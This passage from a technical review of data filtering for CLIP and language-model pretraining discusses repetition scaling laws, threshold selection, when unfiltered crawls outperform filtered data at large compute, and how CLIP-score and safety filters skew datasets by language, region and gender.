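Keeping only the best tenth remains the right choice for almost eight passes, even though the second tenth becomes more useful after little more than one repeat. The repeat counts indicate which data would help most in the next step of a run already under way, while the best share to keep depends on the whole run. A model that trains on a mixture from the start gives up some of the rapid early progress that the best pairs would have brought. Starting with the best pairs and adding weaker data later might preserve that early progress and still benefit from the added data, but the law's experiments kept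 each dataset fixed throughout training.

### How far to trust the law

Its main advantage is that it requires less training than testing every threshold at the full budget. One run of ten passes on each of four tenths takes 512 million samples in total. Testing four thresholds at 640 million samples each would take 2.56 billion, five times as many, and a new budget would require new runs.

Goyal and colleagues name three limits:

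- **Batch size.** All their runs on this pool used batches of 4,096, and the results of contrastive training depend considerably on batch size.
- **Pool size.** They don't know whether exponents and half-lives measured on one pool would hold for a pool of similar quality 100 times as large.
- **Diversity.** The rule for mixtures assumes that half-lives change only with the amount of data, but combining pools with different content could change them in more complicated ways.

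The second limit matters most for large datasets. If half-lives grew in proportion to the pool, the best tenth of DataComp's largest pool would have a half-life of 436 repeats. Repetition would then do almost no harm at that pool's standard training budget, and the strictest filter should perform best. Yet keeping the top 30% by CLIP score gave better average performance at that scale than keeping the top 25%. The scores and models differ from those used to derive the law, and the average is noisy, so this result doesn't refute the law, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate the half-lives that far.

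The team also tested the law on another group's much larger runs, which used two versions of the image encoder, pools of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs, and budgets from 3 to 34 billion samples. The law predicted the models' errors accurately. But these models were trained on different amounts of LAION data, not on separate grades of one pool, so the test mainly supports the part of the law about repetition.

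The fitted numbers are also less precise than their two decimal places would imply. Standard fitting software gave unstable answers because many combinations of values matched the same measurements, so the team tried every combination on a fixed grid. They kept a separate half-life for each tenth, since a single shared value fitted much worse. For a new dataset, reusing this method is safer than copying the number 4.36.

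### What language models add

Language models repeat their data much less often than CLIP models do, but researchers have studied repetition in them more closely. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models and found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. After that, the benefit of each further pass fell, eventually to zero. The CLIP law predicts a somewhat larger loss from repetition, with four passes leaving about 6% more removable error than new pairs would.

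Filtered text seems to tolerate repetition about as well as ordinary web text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found little difference among three collections filtered to different degrees. But a strict filter can still leave too little text. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 140 billion for a model with 7 billion parameters. When the filtered collection had fewer distinct tokens than the recommended amount, repeating it could give a worse model than one pass over the larger collection it came from.

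*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) tested five mixtures of web text, in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the text was filtered. Models trained on a larger share of unfiltered text were consistently worse, presumably when repetition was the same. However, training once on all the unfiltered text worked better than training repeatedly on the strictly filtered text, and a filter of medium strictness probably worked better than either. The study also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated data. Two models with the same data and training budget may therefore need different filtering thresholds.

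#### The best share without any repetition

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) shows that the best share to keep can grow with compute even when nothing repeats. It introduces BETR, short for benchmark-targeted ranking, which favours web documents that resemble test questions. The method has three steps:

1. Turn 10 million sampled documents, and training examples from the target tests, into vectors.
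2. For each test example, rank all the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it gets from any example.
3. Train a simple text classifier to recognise the top tenth of these documents, then use it to rank the whole collection.

The team kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the tokens and trained 53 models on each selection, from 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters. They then fitted curves to find the best share $F$, in percent, for a given amount of compute $C$, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). They did this for two web collections, Nemotron-CC and DCLM-RefinedWeb:

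$$F_{\text{Nemotron}}=4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25},\qquad F_{\text{RefinedWeb}}=6\times10^{-3}\,C^{0.14}$$

A hundredfold rise in compute multiplies the best share by $100^{0.25}\approx 3.2$ for Nemotron-CC and by $100^{0.14}\approx 1.9$ for DCLM-RefinedWeb. If 10% was right before, the new best shares would be about 32% and 19%. These are the shares the two formulas give at particular amounts of compute:

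| Compute | Nemotron-CC | DCLM-RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ FLOPs | 4% | 4% |
| $10^{22}$ FLOPs | 13% | 7% |
| $10^{23}$ FLOPs | 22% | 10% |

Repetition can't explain this growth, because even the top 3% of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens is about 189 billion, more than the 152 billion used in the longest of these runs. The team suggests that larger models can learn from noisier but more varied text that would only hinder smaller ones.

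The difference between the two collections may come from the quality of their lower-ranked documents. A language model had already rewritten some of the worst documents in Nemotron-CC, so loosening the filter there probably adds better text than it does in DCLM-RefinedWeb. Whatever the reason, an exponent measured on one pool can't be assumed to hold for another.

In these calculations the model grows along with its training data. For a model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, the best share of Nemotron-CC grew only as $D^{0.13}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. A hundred times as many tokens would raise it by a factor of 1.8. In the CLIP experiments, which also used a fixed model, the best share of the data tripled when the number of samples rose twentyfold, from 32 to 640 million. Images and text may behave differently, but the contrast suggests that repetition caused most of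 the increase in the CLIP experiments.

Both formulas probably give shares that are too small for real projects, for two reasons. First, they assume unlimited data. Production models often train on 15 trillion tokens or more, and the top 10% of Nemotron-CC has only 630 billion, so reaching 15 trillion would take about 24 passes. Second, the team optimised the ranking for the same ten tests it used to find the best share. In a separate experiment with DCLM-RefinedWeb, a model trained on the top 10% beat one trained on unfiltered text by 3.2 points on these ten tests, but the two tied at 44.2% on 39 others. A developer who wants a general model might do better by keeping a larger share than either formula gives.

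The formulas are based on runs of up to about $6\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, so the last row of the table is already an extrapolation. If extrapolated much further, the Nemotron-CC formula reaches 100%, meaning no filter, at about $4\times10^{25}$ FLOPs, and the DCLM-RefinedWeb formula reaches it at about $10^{30}$. The team warns that another kind of curve may fit better near 100%. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) directly examines the no-filter case for language models.

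### Setting a threshold from small runs

Small experiments are the only practical way to compare many thresholds, but they can easily lead to the wrong choice. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) explains that this happens because a small run and the final run may use the same data mixture but repeat the scarce, high-quality part a very different number of times.

Suppose a team has a billion image-text pairs, a final training budget of 5 billion samples and a filter that keeps the top 10%. The final run will make 50 passes over 100 million pairs. A trial with 50 million samples from the same pairs makes only half a pass, so no pair repeats and the trial favours strict filters.

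The team could instead shrink the pool along with the budget, to 10 million pairs and 50 million samples. The trial then makes the same 50 passes, but over only a million pairs. If half-lives grow with the size of the pool, as Goyal and colleagues found, this trial exaggerates the harm from repetition and makes loose filters look better than they are. Running both trials is therefore more informative than running one, since the right threshold probably lies between their results. The choice is easy if both trials give the same threshold.

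The experiments above suggest this procedure:

1. Fix the final model, the number of samples it will see and the tests that matter. Set aside some other tests for a final check.
2. Remove duplicates before counting passes, because copies are repetition too. For *InfoLaw* (2026), a study of repetition in text, removing near-duplicates reduced 15 trillion tokens to 3.7 trillion. One pass over the original collection would have shown a model the average text about four times.
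3. Score the pool and find the cut-off for each share under consideration. A random sample is enough for this. The BETR team used 100,000 documents, which for a target of 10% gives an error of about 0.1 percentage points.
4. Calculate the number of passes in the final run for each share. Ten passes are acceptable in many CLIP experiments, while 50 are a warning.
5. Divide the best-ranked part of the pool into equal slices. Train a small model on each for up to ten passes, test it after every second pass, and fit $b$ and $\tau$. Train one more model on a random mixture of the slices to check that the averages hold.
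6. Use the rule for mixtures to predict the error at the final budget, and pick the two or three most promising thresholds.
7. Test those on a series of larger runs, increasing the pool, the model and the number of samples. If the best threshold becomes looser at each step, choose one slightly looser than the last winner.

Testing only the best few filters at several scales keeps the amount of training manageable. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) did this with filters for web text, because running every possible combination at every scale would have taken thousands of runs. The team first tested single quality labels at one scale, with 42.8 billion tokens per run, and used the best of them to build 12 combined filters. They tested these at the same scale and kept only the strongest for the full series of larger and smaller runs. Those filters ranked in the same order at the first scale as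 in the full series.

A conventional scaling law, which relates error only to total compute, isn't suitable for step 6. *InfoLaw* found that such laws work well when no data repeats, but not when training repeats some data and favours the better parts. *InfoLaw* also samples good documents more often than mediocre ones instead of using a single cut-off. This is worth trying when two thresholds perform about equally, because it keeps weaker data available but gives it less weight.

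A small lead in test scores shouldn't decide the choice between thresholds. In ten repeated runs of BETR's model with about 7 billion parameters, the average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and the score on one test had a standard deviation of 1.33. The difference between two runs' averages therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.34 points, so a lead of less than 0.7 could easily be luck. If two thresholds are that close, the looser one is safer because it leaves more new data for a longer run later.

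#### Signs that the threshold is wrong

A growing gap between training loss and validation loss (the loss on similar data held out of training) is the clearest sign that a filter is too strict. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, both losses fell together at first. With heavy repetition, the training loss then dropped quickly to zero while the validation loss rose, which means the models were memorising their data. The same check should be possible for a CLIP model, using image-text pairs that passed the filter but were held out of training.

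Accuracy can level off before this happens. If a model stops improving while one trained on more loosely filtered data keeps improving, as in the LAION comparison, the first model has too few distinct pairs for its training budget. Training on a random subset of the same size, the control used with DataComp, shows how much accuracy is lost by using a smaller dataset.

A filter that is too loose causes less obvious symptoms, because the model usually keeps improving, only slowly. The best evidence that a filter is too loose is that a stricter threshold gives higher accuracy at the final budget, not just in a short trial. Another sign is that the lowest-ranked slice has a weak exponent even on its first pass, while the best slice has lost little of its value through repetition. Another pass over the better data would then use the training time more effectively than the weak slice does.

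Training loss alone can't show which of two filtering thresholds is better. Simple, uniform text is easy to predict, so it gives a low loss whether or not the model learns much from it. For CLIP, a filter that keeps only very distinctive pairs could also lower the loss by making the matching task easier. Thresholds therefore have to be compared on the same tests for every dataset. The gap between training and validation loss is useful only for diagnosing a single run.

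## Whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful

If the best share of a crawl to keep grows with the training budget, then with a large enough budget it should be best to train on the whole crawl, unfiltered. Researchers have now seen this happen with language models trained on small samples of the web. Nobody seems to have tested it properly on image-text pairs, where there are reasons to expect it to take more compute, if it happens at all.

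### Text models trained on the raw crawl

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, published in May 2026, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto of Stanford University drew random samples of Common Crawl, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens. They filtered the samples in standard ways and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on the results. Most studies of filters fix the training budget. This one looked for the lowest loss that a dataset $D$ can give at any budget:

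$$\mathcal L^{\star}(D)=\min_{M,N}\ \text{loss of a model with } M \text{ parameters after } N \text{ training steps on } D$$

The loss is an average over three collections: C4 (cleaned web pages), FineWeb-Edu (educational pages) and Cosmopedia (machine-written texts). All three are tidier than the raw crawl, so the test doesn't favour models trained on messy text.

The team tried five filters on the smallest sample. The last column follows from the shares.

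| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a language detector scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of the above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
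| DCLM-Baseline | The best of RefinedWeb according to a text classifier, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

At 15 million parameters, the model trained on the raw sample never caught up with those trained on the four larger filtered sets, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the raw sample eventually beat those trained on any of the five filtered sets, and larger models did so after less training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw sample reached the lowest loss. Scores on three question-answering tests were noisier but followed roughly the same trends.

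DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 14 million tokens are very few for a large model. The team therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens from DCLM-Baseline, more than RefinedWeb had left, and the raw sample still did better.

Most surprisingly, keeping the tokens that failed the English filter, over 70% of the raw total, improved predictions of English text. Removing non-English captions had helped DataComp's models, but their training budget was fixed.

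### Adding junk on purpose

The team then made the data worse by adding documents of meaningless words, drawn from a list of 10,000 random combinations of three to eight letters. In separate runs, they added real web pages from outside the sample with all their words shuffled.

The smallest model did worse with any amount of shuffled text. At 330 million parameters, models trained with added shuffled pages overtook those trained without them after about 11 billion tokens. The exception was the model given the most shuffled text, eight times as much as normal text, which still hadn't caught up after 100 billion tokens. A model can learn from a shuffled page which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". The meaningless words contain no such information. They barely affected larger models, and a 20% dose even helped slightly, perhaps because it discouraged memorisation.

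Junk data can still make training fail. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean documents and repeated each run with 20 random seeds. Some runs with noise diverged, meaning that their loss rose and stayed high, while no run on clean text did. Larger models diverged more often than smaller ones, especially if they had many layers. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs when only 5% of the tokens were noise.

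Random tokens drawn from a set of five did much more damage than tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000, and Zhang and colleagues used the most harmful kind of noise in their tests of model size. The Stanford team used a far more varied list and kept its junk in separate documents, which may be why its models tolerated it. Real web pages contain long runs of digits and hash codes, so removing these with a simple rule seems sensible even when training without a quality filter.

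A model's tolerance for noise may also depend on how training starts. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) reports that language models tolerated noise better, including the noise in real web text, when they were first trained briefly on sequences from randomly initialised networks.

### How much compute it would take

The raw crawl needs more training to outperform filtered data when the pool is larger. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. The largest pool, 15 times the size of the smallest, therefore needed about 150 times as much training. With an 80-million-parameter model, the raw crawl overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

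Mohri and colleagues used such crossing points to project how much compute the raw crawl would need to beat RefinedWeb on the full DCLM pool of 240 trillion tokens. They got about $10^{30}$ FLOPs whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the pool.

The two projections have the same training compute but very different model sizes. Training compute is roughly $6MN$, where $M$ is the number of parameters and $N$ here is the number of training tokens. At 600 tokens per parameter, $10^{30}$ FLOPs would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for some 42 passes over the crawl. With the same compute and four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters.

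The Stanford team puts today's frontier training runs at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOPs, one two-thousandth of the projected amount. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the same figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it lists. It estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, runs would reach the projected amount a little under five years after Grok 4's release in 2025. The Stanford team also cites a slower forecast, in which runs reach $10^{29}$ FLOPs by 2030.

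The projection extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample, and each fitted line has at most one point per model size. Some of those points are extrapolated from runs that ended before the raw crawl had outperformed the filtered data. With so few points, the nearly perfect fits ($R^2$ above 0.99) are weak support. Duplicates also become more common as a pool grows. The samples date from before 2023, so they contain little of the machine-written text that now appears on about a quarter of pages.

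The BETR formula for DCLM-RefinedWeb also reached 100% at about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, but this is a coincidence. That formula gives the best share of an already filtered collection to keep, while the Stanford projection compares a filtered collection with the raw crawl.

### Why a large model can absorb bad data

Mohri and colleagues explain their results by spare capacity. A large network can handle bad text in parts that don't interact with the parts it uses for good text, whereas a small network has no parts to spare. They prove a version of this for a very simple model, a matrix of rank $r$, which can store $r$ separate patterns. If each kind of text has its own recognisable inputs, the lowest possible error is

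$$\text{unavoidable noise}+\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2$$

where $\rho$ is the number of patterns in the data and $\sigma_j^2$ is the error from leaving out pattern $j$, with the costliest pattern first. Suppose there are three unrelated patterns: encyclopedia articles with a cost of 4, spam with a cost of 2 and poetry with a cost of 1. A model with room for two patterns stores the articles and the spam, and does badly on poetry. Filtering out the spam makes room for poetry. A model with room for three stores everything, so the filter gains it nothing.

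The proof covers a linear model with unlimited data. It shows why bad data might do no harm, but not why shuffled pages would help. The experiments on real networks didn't directly test for the separate parts.

The assumption of recognisable inputs matters most. A few words are enough to identify a page as shuffled, but a model has no words to use when it predicts the first token. When the team measured the loss on only the first token of each document, models trained with shuffled pages lost their advantage. The team doesn't expect larger models to change this.

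Falsehoods written in good prose are a more serious exception. "The capital of France is Copenhagen" looks just like a correct sentence about capitals, so a model can't set it aside by its style, and enough copies would teach it the wrong capital. To see how common such text is, the team searched the crawl for documents with rare keywords from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. These are the average numbers of documents:

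| Subject | Support the answer | Contradict it | Take no side |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 20.72 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 27.55 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 24.47 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 25.53 |

In every subject, at least 92% of the documents that take a side are right. But these are textbook facts, which few people have a motive to misstate. The check doesn't cover news, health advice or product claims. Also, a language model reading only the text could not have caught a plausible caption attached to the wrong photograph.

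An appendix to the study works out when a filter would help against falsehoods. It treats a model's answer as a weighted vote among similar training examples. If a share $P$ of them is right, and the filter keeps a share $T$ of the right ones and $F$ of the wrong ones, the share that is right after filtering is

$$P'=\frac{P}{P+(1-P)\,F/T}$$

The filter helps only if it keeps a smaller share of the wrong examples than of the right ones. Suppose 94% of examples are right at the start. A filter that keeps 90% of the right examples and 50% of the wrong ones raises this to 97%. A filter that scores polished writing highly might instead keep 50% of the right examples and 90% of the wrong ones, which would lower $P'$ to 90%. For the flooded street from earlier, such a filter could keep the fluent caption that names the wrong city and drop clumsy but true ones.

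### When repeating good data wins

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) seems to contradict the Stanford result. It compares RefinedWeb with a version of DCLM-Baseline made up of the top tenth of RefinedWeb. At several compute budgets, ten passes over the smaller set beat one pass over the larger.

This worked only with stronger weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at each training step and so discourages memorisation. The table shows average scores over 22 tests for a 12.6-billion-parameter model, trained in every case on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline.

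| Passes | Normal weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Doubling the weight decay recovers more than half of the performance lost by training for ten passes over the data. The Stanford team tuned weight decay for its runs too, so weight decay doesn't explain the different outcomes.

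The two studies use RefinedWeb in opposite roles. In the 2025 study, it is the loosely filtered set, and the model trains on it once. In the 2026 study, it is one of the strictly filtered sets and is compared with the raw crawl, which may be repeated for as long as that helps. The models also differ in size relative to their data. The 12.6-billion-parameter model has one parameter for every 20 tokens of RefinedWeb, while the 1-billion-parameter model in the Stanford experiments has more parameters than the smallest pool has tokens.

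The results differ because of how much compute there was relative to the available data, not because of absolute compute. The 12.6-billion-parameter run took about $1.9\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, some 30 times as much as the 1-billion-parameter model needed for the raw crawl to win on the 10-billion-token pool. A model with little compute relative to its data can't get through everything worth learning, so it does better on the best tenth, while a model with plenty exhausts that tenth and needs the rest. The 2025 team expected this, writing that if data were much scarcer than compute, a few passes over RefinedWeb would probably beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline. If the $10^{30}$ projection is even roughly right, anyone with access to the full crawl still has little compute relative to data and should filter.

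Developers can include fewer copies of weaker documents instead of deleting them. The 2025 team also varied the number of copies of each document in a 138-billion-token training set. Training on up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the weaker ones gave a score of 41.2, compared with 40.4 for five copies of only the best. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a larger version of this idea at Marin, an open language-model project. Marin sorts its text into 40 topics and five quality bands, then uses over 1,000 small training runs to learn how often to sample each of the 200 groups. Held describes some of the text as relatively low in quality but still useful, because models will encounter messy text when people use them.

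### What carries over to images

A direct test would train models of many sizes on filtered and unfiltered versions of one pool of image-text pairs, until further training stops helping. There appears to be no such experiment from 2026. *ITO* (2026), which introduces a method for training image-text models, leaves for future work even a comparison of curated and noisy subsets of the same corpus. The test would not need to be very large, since a 330-million-parameter model was enough to show the effect in text.

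One reason for doubt is that a mismatched caption is more like a wrong label than like random text, and the two affect language models very differently. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), flipping 40% of the labels reduced performance by 21% on average, while adding typing errors mostly improved it. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested models that classify an item using similar labelled examples. When 30% of the labels were wrong, performance fell by 3.9 points if the errors were random and by 7.0 points if they named a similar class. By analogy, captioning a picture of a red bicycle "blue bicycle" might do more harm than captioning it "bowl of soup", though neither study used image-text pairs.

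Whether filtering still helps also depends on whether the model can recognise a bad pair. CLIP's text encoder can learn that "IMG_2187.jpg" is a file name, much as a language model learns to recognise a random string. But if a bicycle photograph has a fluent caption from another page, neither encoder's input looks wrong on its own. A vision-language model has an easier task, because it has the picture as input while it predicts the caption word by word. If the bicycle photograph's caption begins "A bowl of", the model could in principle detect the mismatch and predict the rest from the text alone.

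In Pareek and colleagues' theory, random mismatches only slow learning, because they cancel out over enough pairs. Systematic errors, such as captions that match only the text printed in the image, wouldn't cancel.

Model size is the other reason for doubt. OpenAI's CLIP models with the ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 encoders have only about 150 million and 430 million parameters. DataComp's largest pool has about 30 pairs for every parameter of the larger model, and researchers have trained image-text models on 100 billion unfiltered pairs. In the text experiments, even a model with one parameter for every ten tokens needed ten passes before the raw crawl outperformed filtered data. If capacity matters in the same way for images, contrastive encoders are well within the range where filtering helps.

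Training on unfiltered pairs can also work better with small encoders, but for a different reason. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, training on the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score beat training on all of them after 12.8 million samples, averaging 15.8% against 13.5%, but did worse after eight times as many. The model's size was fixed, as it was for Goyal and colleagues' crossover at about 450 million samples, and the disadvantage of repeating pairs is enough to explain the reversal.

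*20/20 Vision Language Models* found that curation helped about as much at 4 billion parameters as at 1 billion. However, it tested this over a narrow range of sizes, at a single training length, and not on a raw crawl.

The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest case from that year of a filter doing harm. It compares an image generator trained on 1.18 billion images with one trained on the 43% that passed extra rules on size, shape, brightness, colour, watermarks and how natural the image looked. After the same amount of training, the filtered model scored lower on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects (0.624 vs 0.648), and on OneIG, a broader test (0.348 vs 0.436). Repetition probably isn't the main cause, because the filtered model made only about 3.2 passes over its data, compared with 1.4 for the other. More than 90% of the drop on OneIG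 came from one of its five parts, drawing legible text, where the score fell from 0.524 to 0.118. The rules had presumably removed many posters, signs and pages with white backgrounds. The experiment can't show whether mismatched captions are harmless, because four fifths of the time the models trained on captions written by another model.

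## What filters remove besides noise

The extra rules for MOSS-Image probably removed posters and signs along with bad pictures. Filters based on CLIP scores also remove some good data on languages, places and people that were rare in the scoring model's training data, and the loss barely shows up in standard benchmark results.

### Why an English-trained score ranks other material lower

OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. If a photograph of a temple has an accurate Telugu caption, the text encoder's vector captures little of the caption's meaning, so the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors is low. A filter that uses one cut-off for every pair can't distinguish this low score from that of a wrong caption.

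Translating the caption helps only partly, because the image encoder has gaps too. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained only on English image-text pairs mistook Iran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Canada, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. A filter using such a model would score the caption "CN Tower" above the correct one for a photo of Milad Tower.

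The preference can also pass from one generation of models to the next. LAION's makers chose pairs with OpenAI's CLIP, and other teams then trained new CLIP models on LAION and used them for scoring. *CuRe* (2025), a study of cultural gaps in image generators, cites evidence that CLIP models trained on LAION-2B favour America and Europe, and warns that these models overrate generators trained on the same data.

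### A hundred billion unfiltered pairs

The largest experiment on this comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, removing harmful images and personal information but applying no quality or language filter. They also drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs, then trained CLIP-style models on each set for 100 billion samples. Compute was therefore equal, with one pass over the full set and ten over the 10-billion subset.

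Several of the tests use Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 63 countries. In the geolocation test, a simple classifier gets ten example photographs per place and must work out from the model's image vectors where other photographs come from. These are the results for the medium-sized model (ViT-L):

| Test | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.3% | 71.5% |
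| Finding the caption for a picture (COCO) | 52.8% | 54.7% |
| Finding the Telugu caption for a picture | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| Dollar Street, geolocation | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| Naming landmarks worldwide | 53.6% | 54.3% |

For the largest model, the average over 15 standard tests rose by less than 0.1 points, while the average over six cultural tests rose by 2.3 points. But most of the cultural gain came from geolocation, which tests whether the image vectors contain clues to a place, such as the style of a kitchen, not whether the model can name a stove in a poor household. With more data, the medium model got slightly worse at naming objects and the largest got slightly better.

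### What the filters did

Wang and colleagues also built three sets of 5 billion pairs. The first is a random sample of the English pairs. The second contains the English pairs with the highest scores from OpenAI's CLIP. For the third, they trained their own model to recognise matching pairs and set its threshold to keep 5 billion. The table shows ViT-L models after training on 30 billion samples, or six passes over a set.

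| Test | Random English | CLIP filter | Own filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| Average of 15 standard tests | 76.8% | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Dollar Street, geolocation | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Naming landmarks worldwide | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Average of six cultural tests | 50.5% | 45.0% | 38.2% |

Filtering with CLIP raised scores by 1.1 points on the standard tests and lowered them by 5.5 on the cultural ones. Both the CLIP-filtered set and the random set are in English, so the loss can't come from discarding other languages. The loss is again much larger in geolocation (9.2 points on average over three tests) than in naming objects and landmarks (1.8 points).

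After 1 billion training samples, the CLIP filter was 3.4 points ahead on the standard tests and only 0.8 points behind on the cultural ones. With longer training, its lead shrank and its deficit grew. This fits the general pattern that strict filters suit short training runs, but a team that checked only the standard tests would have missed the growing deficit on the cultural ones.

Keeping only English pairs seems to reduce geolocation accuracy even more than the CLIP ranking does. The same kind of model trained on the full multilingual set reached 40.5% in Dollar Street geolocation after 33 billion samples, 13 points higher than with random English pairs, but its ImageNet accuracy was 69.3%, more than six points lower than with those pairs.

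Pouget and colleagues tested the language rule more directly, with three training runs per dataset and 10 billion samples each. Training on pairs in all languages with machine-translated captions, rather than on English pairs alone, raised accuracy on landmarks from 43.8% to 49.5% and on Dollar Street objects from 48.5% to 50.0%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.4% to 68.2%. Without translation, the Dollar Street gain was 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs.

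The English-only models recognised 62.4% of objects from the richest households but 29.9% from those with less than $200 a month. Training on all languages with translation narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points.

### Who and what DataComp's filter drops

Benchmarks show the damage only after training. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues examined the data directly. They applied DataComp's standard CLIP filter, which keeps 30% of pairs, to the pool of 12.8 million pairs and compared retention rates between groups. DataComp doesn't record who is in a picture, so they inferred it from keywords, a commercial face analyser and the position of each face in CLIP's embedding space. The figure below for other languages is calculated from their English figure and the overall rate.

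| Group | Retention rate |
|---|---|
| Whole pool | 30% |
| English captions | 48% |
| Captions in all other languages | about 20% |
| Captions with "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| Faces classed as male | 28% |
| Faces classed as female | 25% |
| Faces classed as Black and male | 35% |
| Faces classed as Black and female | 29% |

English makes up 35.5% of the pool but about 57% of what the filter keeps. After English, the languages with the highest retention rates are Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese. The filter also keeps a smaller share of pages from non-Western country domains and from news sites outside the United States and Britain. Among English captions, these regional differences are smaller but don't disappear.

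Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. The face analyser labelled 42% more images as showing men than women in the unfiltered pool, and 64% more in the filtered set. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes a larger share of groups that were already scarce.

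The pattern isn't universal. Faces classed as Black had the highest retention rate of the four racial groups, although about two thirds of the faces in the pool were classed as white. Those classed as Asian had the lowest. The rate for "woman" is high partly because such captions are in English. As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, a group's pictures may come from sites with worse alt-text, so a low rate doesn't prove that the filter is unfair to that group.

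Images from stock photo sites passed the filter far more often than images from any other category of website. The filter should favour them, because their captions are written to match the picture, but this also tilts the dataset towards staged scenes and images that are for sale.

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) measured which groups 131 trained CLIP models associate with pleasant words and pictures. The training dataset mattered more than architecture or size, and models trained on data selected by filtering networks showed the strongest associations. But the measure combines tests on race, gender and age with tests of whether models associate flowers with pleasantness more than insects. Better models score higher on the flower and insect tests, so part of the result may reflect model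 quality rather than prejudice.

Filtering even gave a better result on one of Google DeepMind's measurements. When asked to label random pictures "male" or "female", the model trained on random English pairs chose "male" 81% of the time, while the model trained on CLIP-filtered pairs chose it 64% of the time.

### How a safety filter changed DALL·E 2

A filter can skew a dataset even if it doesn't score captions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published in 2022, describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator. The company set the filters to miss as few of these images as possible, so they removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless.

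OpenAI tested the filters on GLIDE, an earlier generator. Given the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, while one trained on filtered data drew almost only men. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

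The correction gives more weight to the kinds of images that the filter thinned out. A small classifier looks at an image $x$ and estimates the probability $P$ that it came from the unfiltered set rather than the filtered one, when both are equally likely at the start. The image's weight in training is then

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{1-P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}$$

Suppose half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs are now one third of the remaining photographs. For a dog, $P$ is $\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/3}=0.6$ and the weight is 1.5. For a cat, $P$ is about 0.43 and the weight is 0.75. Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the equal split.

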